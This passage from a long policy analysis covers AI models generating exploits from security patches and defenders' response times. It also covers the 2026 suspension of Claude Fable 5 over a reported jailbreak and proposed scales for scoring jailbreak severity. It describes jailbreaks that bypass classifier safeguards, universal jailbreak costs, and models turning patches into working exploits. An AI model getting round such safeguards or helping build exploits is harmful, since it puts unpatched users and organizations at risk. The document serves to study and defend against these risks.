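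Z.ai created a much shorter buffer. Axios reports that the company announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls and gave selected security partners access. Two weeks is enough for about 200 repairs at Mozilla's April pace, or 14 at the older pace.

### Repairs that reveal the flaw

Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. This used to require scarce expertise, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working exploits on its own from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code.

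By October 2026, this no longer required a restricted model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, after Mozilla had published the repaired code but before it had shipped the updates. Even users who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a while. To protect them, Mozilla would have to shorten the time between publishing a repair and shipping it.

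Users still have to install an update after it ships. In its December advice, the NCSC told organizations to repair flaws within hours rather than days. In one of the tests Kumari describes, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours to build an exploit from two publicly known flaws, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in charges. If an attacker could build an exploit from a new update just as quickly, an organization that installed the update in six hours would be safe from that exploit, while one that took three days would be exposed for 64 hours.

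Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after fixing a bug, to protect people who update slowly. That precaution is less useful if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

Delaying GLM-5.3's arrival by a few months would protect users from only some of the attacks the model makes easier. Users who update would be safe from the flaws Mozilla finds and fixes during the delay, but each time Mozilla fixes a flaw later, attackers could try to exploit it before users install the update. Organizations need a faster way to install those later updates, and they can use the delay to build one.

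### Defenders who can't move that fast

Mozilla has a skilled security team and can send updates directly to its users. Most organizations depend on other companies' software and may not know which of their systems are connected to the internet. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of openly releasing dangerous capabilities argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

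Suppose safeguards delay attackers' access to an unprotected model by four months, and a medical device manufacturer needs the first month to find and repair a flaw. A hospital that updates the device once a year, at a random time, has a 25 percent chance of installing the repair in the three months that remain. That chance would rise to 50 percent if either the delay were seven months or the hospital updated every six months.

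Some evidence suggests that many organizations haven't used the time well. AISI said in April that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly defended systems and that more models with the same abilities were likely to follow. Eight months later, Peter Haigh warned that the newest models might break into some UK companies' networks because the security practices the NCSC commonly saw were still poor. This was his opinion, not a survey finding. Attackers' models had also improved by then, so some defenders may have made progress and still fallen behind.

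Because open-weight models are likely to match Astra during 2027, Haigh told organizations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also made familiar recommendations, such as removing unnecessary systems from the internet, protecting administrators' accounts and rehearsing the response to an attack. Organizations should replace exposed systems that they can't scan, repair or monitor, or take them offline, and until then assume that attackers may already be inside. A company could do some of this within a four-month delay, but replacing old equipment could take much longer.

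The software developer who writes as jyn credits Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's program for cyber defenders, with doing a lot of good before GLM-5.3 came out. But jyn thinks nearly anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3-Flash day and night and automate repeated cyberattacks with very little human work. Epoch estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading models within a year, so even an attacker who can't rent servers wouldn't have to wait much longer.

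Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. This is most plausible for defenses that a supplier can install for everyone at once. But a hospital still needs staff to install and test a software fix, no matter how good the model that wrote it is.

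### Why a few months buy less in biology

Defenses against biological attacks often take longer to build than software repairs. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that even programs aiming to produce a working, approved vaccine in 100 days would be much too slow. The Omicron variant of the coronavirus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the first 100 days after scientists sequenced it. A virus released in several airports at once could spread even faster.

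Delaying an attack by four months wouldn't normally give society a head start on a vaccine, even if making one takes only 100 days. Work on a vaccine for a new virus can't begin until someone finds and sequences the virus, which would usually happen after the attack. If safeguards postponed an attack from January 1 to May 1, the vaccine would be ready in August instead of April, and the virus would still have had 100 days to spread.

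The delay from safeguards helps if people use it to prepare. A hypothetical outbreak doubles every ten days and has infected 100 people when scientists sequence the virus. If a vaccine took another 100 days, about 102,000 people would have been infected by the time it arrived. If better preparation cut the wait to 70 days, the number would be 12,800, an eighth as many. Governments could also build defenses that don't depend on knowing the virus, such as screening DNA orders or stocking protective equipment.

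Many of these preparations would take longer than a delay of a few months. If a national system for detecting new viruses took three years to build, a six-month delay would cover only a sixth of that time, and the unfinished system might detect very little. Safeguards on later models wouldn't extend the delay, because once an open-weight model could give an attacker the necessary help, the attacker could keep using it while the system was being built.

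The cyber lags may be a poor guide to the delay in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. Developers of open-weight biological models can remove dangerous material from the training data, which might keep a released model from matching the dangerous capabilities of safeguarded models. In October 2026, AISI reported that this kind of filtering worked well on models that analyze proteins, with little loss of other capabilities. But users might be able to undo its effect by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. In that case, filtering would delay people who lack the data and skill for fine-tuning more than it would delay a well-equipped laboratory.

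Some developers of specialized biological tools use managed access, letting only approved people run them. In October, AISI described a test of whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from little information. The answer affects how much managed access can achieve, because a successful rebuild would provide an equivalent tool without access controls, even if the original never leaked. Suppose a research team spends two years on a tool and publishes a paper about it. If an agent could produce an equally good copy in a week, managed access would delay anyone with such an agent by about a week. If the copy were much less accurate, or the agent needed an expert to correct it, managed access would still keep novices from much of what the original tool can do.

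Safeguards on the coding agents could also help protect restricted biological tools. A hosted agent's classifiers might block a request to rebuild one, and monitoring might identify the person who asked. An attacker would then have to get past those safeguards or wait for an open-weight agent that could rebuild the tool. How long managed access keeps a biological tool from attackers could then depend on how quickly open-weight models improve at programming.

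## The Fable 5 suspension and the dispute over standards

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it warned that people would probably find ways to jailbreak it. Three days later, the US government acted on a report of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, and the company withdrew the model from all its customers for more than two weeks. Developers and governments had no agreed test for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model should be taken offline, and the dispute led developers to start writing one.

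### From release to restored access

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem, though it also sells competing models.

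On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It reached the company at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

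Reports differ about Lutnick's reasons. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported in a story published by The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The accounts could both be right if Lutnick named a general danger without giving evidence of it. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics.

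In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports another explanation. A senior official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had damaged the government's trust. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. These tensions make it hard to tell how much the jailbreak itself contributed to the decision.

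More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On June 26, Lutnick let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's (2026) *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions after Anthropic*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

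Export controls were an awkward way to deal with a jailbreak. Customers use these models remotely, and experts told Reuters that export regulations don't cover remote access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls the controls a "blunt tool". They also restricted access by nationality instead of by risk. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital's security team lost access.

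### What the bypass gave an attacker

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic argued that Fable 5's safeguards were working as intended. It said it had aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to catch those that succeeded. To monitor for successful jailbreaks, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it said had a real commercial cost. By this standard, finding a narrow jailbreak doesn't mean the safeguards have failed.

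Anthropic also said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That is probably true, since AISI has found even universal jailbreaks in every system it reported testing. But the government hadn't announced any such rule, and its stated fear of foreign military use went beyond this one finding.

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The only detailed account of these tests is Anthropic's own, which omits how many attempts each model needed.

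If the results are accurate, the demonstration gave attackers almost no uplift. They don't show whether the prompts that got the model to find a few simple flaws would also get it to find difficult ones. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but outsiders would need to see attempts on harder targets to check this.

Anthropic described the behavior as routine defensive work. However, after restoring access, it published a post that lists exploit development among the activities Fable 5's classifiers should block. The exploit demonstration seems to belong in that category, even though Haiku 4.5 could have written it. The classifiers may therefore have missed something that Anthropic designed them to catch but that would not have helped an attacker. That would count as a failure if the classifiers are judged on accuracy, but not if they are judged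 on the harm they prevent.

### Acting before anyone knows the severity

Officials had a better case for suspending Fable 5 on June 12 than the later tests suggest. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a bypass that removed all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic could restore access if the reported bypass proved minor, but nobody could take back exploits or data that attackers had already obtained.

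A day's suspension is worthwhile if

qh > c

where q is the chance that the bypass is serious, h is the expected harm from leaving a seriously compromised model online for another day, and c is the cost of a day without it. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the bypass is serious, in which case each day would do $1 billion of damage, while a day without the model costs its users and developer $10 million. Suspension then prevents an expected $20 million of damage a day, twice what it costs. If two days of testing reduce the chance to 0.5 percent, the expected damage falls to $5 million and the developer should restore access.

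With these invented numbers, a suspension makes sense only while testing continues. The real controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic says it spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and other partners, and also built a fix in that time. Neither side has published a record of when each test finished, so it's unclear whether the last week of the suspension reduced any risk.

Government agencies had reason to worry about the speed of attacks. Satter (2026) reports in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* that the US cyber defense agency, citing AI threats, cut the deadline for officials to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days. An attacker with a serious bypass could have found and exploited flaws over a weekend, before even agencies that met the deadline had repaired them.

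Officials also had to decide whose assessment to trust. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, but it would lose money if the government disagreed. If officials doubted the company's candor, they had good reason to wait for independent tests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI eventually tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their opinion of the original safeguards suggests an earlier independent test might have shortened the suspension.

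A more limited response would have been to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while the tests continued, leaving Fable 5 available for other work. Anthropic already used Opus 4.8 to answer requests that the classifiers blocked. But the limited response would have relied on the same or similar classifiers to detect cybersecurity requests, just after someone had reported a way to evade them.

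The fear that foreign military intelligence would use Fable 5 is harder to reconcile with restoring access. FAR.AI later estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak of the model at more than $14,000, which would be a trivial expense for a state. If access by a state was unacceptable at any price, fixing one bypass couldn't make the model safe enough to restore.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a variation devised by someone who knew about the fix.

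The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder notes that users had already complained about Fable 5's restrictions when it first came out. Anthropic hasn't published the increase in false positives, but even a small one can affect many people. Suppose users send ten million harmless coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flags another 0.2 percent of them, or 20,000. If attackers try the reported technique 1,000 times a day, the classifier blocks at least 990 attempts, which is about 20 additional false positives for each attempt blocked.

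Anthropic limits the inconvenience by notifying the user and passing the request to Opus 4.8, so a programmer still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. An attacker may also get an answer this way, and Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards blocked the request, someone repeating Amazon's test after the repair could have received equivalent help. The repair would then have prevented harm only if the technique could also have made Fable 5 do something that Opus 4.8 couldn't.

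The new false positives came on top of those from the safety margin, which Anthropic had made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
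| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Professional security testers lose the most under this policy. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses, and Anthropic acknowledges that the work in its high-risk category is part of their daily jobs. It plans to keep blocking that work until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust. If Anthropic could reliably verify who is asking, it could shrink the safety margin for approved defenders without making the model easier for others to misuse.

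### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Software security has a standard scale for the severity of flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need one too, because nobody will fully solve the problem and organizations have to decide which cases to deal with first. In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

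The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large speedup for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets or tasks for which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single flaw scores zero.
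- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

The scores are added to give a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Reviewers can raise the level if the total seems too low for the real risk, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak has zero capability gain, scoring stops and it gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

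Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, its capability gain would have been high. If the technique worked only for Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, but reviewers could still have raised the overall level because the draft allows this for a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in common software. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that makes a current model find it has no capability gain and gets CJS-0, although the model does the same thing in both cases.

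On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably also be rated CJS-0, but Anthropic had to compare Fable 5 with other models to establish that. On June 12, an official using the scale would have had to leave capability gain blank or enter a range from zero to four. The scale doesn't cover what to do until the comparison is done. Anthropic promises immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks once it confirms their severity, so its promise doesn't cover that period either. A rule for unscored jailbreaks could set a deadline for testing and specify which functions the developer must restrict until then.

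The comparison with other tools can also hide a problem that developers share. Suppose five developers sell models that anyone can easily jailbreak into giving the same dangerous help. Each developer could score its own jailbreak zero because attackers could use the other four models instead. Attackers would lose this help if all five developers fixed their safeguards, but the scores would give no single developer a reason to fix its own first.

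### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale in November 2026. Business Standard reports that the Forum will test the scale on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21. The scale's four factors closely match Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write the new one.

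| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope (grouped as severity) |
| How soon it becomes a threat | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery (grouped as likelihood) |
| Top score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Overall rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
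| Effect of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating |

The most important change is in the last row. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that gives an attacker slight help that anyone can get (1 on each of the first two axes and 3 on each of the others) gets the same total as one that gives powerful help that is hard to find (the reverse scores). The Forum's limits restrict how much ease of use can raise the first jailbreak's score and how much difficulty of discovery can lower the second's.

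The Forum also redefined the top score for capability gain. A jailbreak now gets a 3 if it makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. Testers can measure this by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model and a version without safeguards, which is easier than deciding whether output is at an expert's level. For scope, a jailbreak gets a 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. This is less strict than Anthropic's definition of a universal cyber jailbreak, which requires the jailbreak to unblock most or all cyber tasks.

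The Forum's scale accounts for the resources needed to evade safeguards through its ease of discovery factor. A jailbreak scores zero on this factor if finding it requires extensive paid model use, privileged access or special infrastructure. A jailbreak that a state could easily find might therefore get a low likelihood score. Separate likelihood scores for novices, criminals and states would show this, but they would make the scale more complicated.

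### Developers grading their own failures

Even with a shared scale, the developer still chooses the scores unless someone else checks them. Fable 5 had already been the subject of a dispute before the suspension. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its release and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that talking the model out of a refusal doesn't disable the separate classifiers. That may all be true, but Anthropic was judging a claim that its own product had failed.

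Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want developers to publish enough detail for an outside expert to apply it. They also propose letting researchers appeal a score to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. A developer that often overruled experts would therefore damage its reputation.

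Many jailbreak reports never lead to an argument over scores. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, because a record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence.

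The suspension seems to have improved how Anthropic handles reports of cyber jailbreaks. Afterward, it opened a program that lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can also tell other affected developers and publish their findings once they agree on timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit outside pressure for the change, because Anthropic kept its stricter confidentiality rules for biological and chemical weapons. But the program doesn't pay for reports, so someone with a valuable jailbreak may still prefer to sell it.

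For the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, score them and notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies. It would follow the example of the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. If it had existed in June, Amazon's researchers could have sent it their report, and its staff could have compared Fable 5 with other models before officials had to choose between Amazon's warning and Anthropic's reassurance. To make such comparisons quickly, it would need experts on call and advance access to the leading models.

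Some critics want the government to take a larger role in setting and checking safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects to companies deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Under the proposal, federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, much as they do for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories, and set the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance.

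These levels would apply to whole models, while the CJS and Forum scales apply to individual jailbreaks. A regulator could combine them by stating in advance, for each hazard level, how severe a jailbreak must be before a developer has to withdraw a model. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts, so the two sides may disagree more about what evidence officials need to use this power than about whether they should have it.
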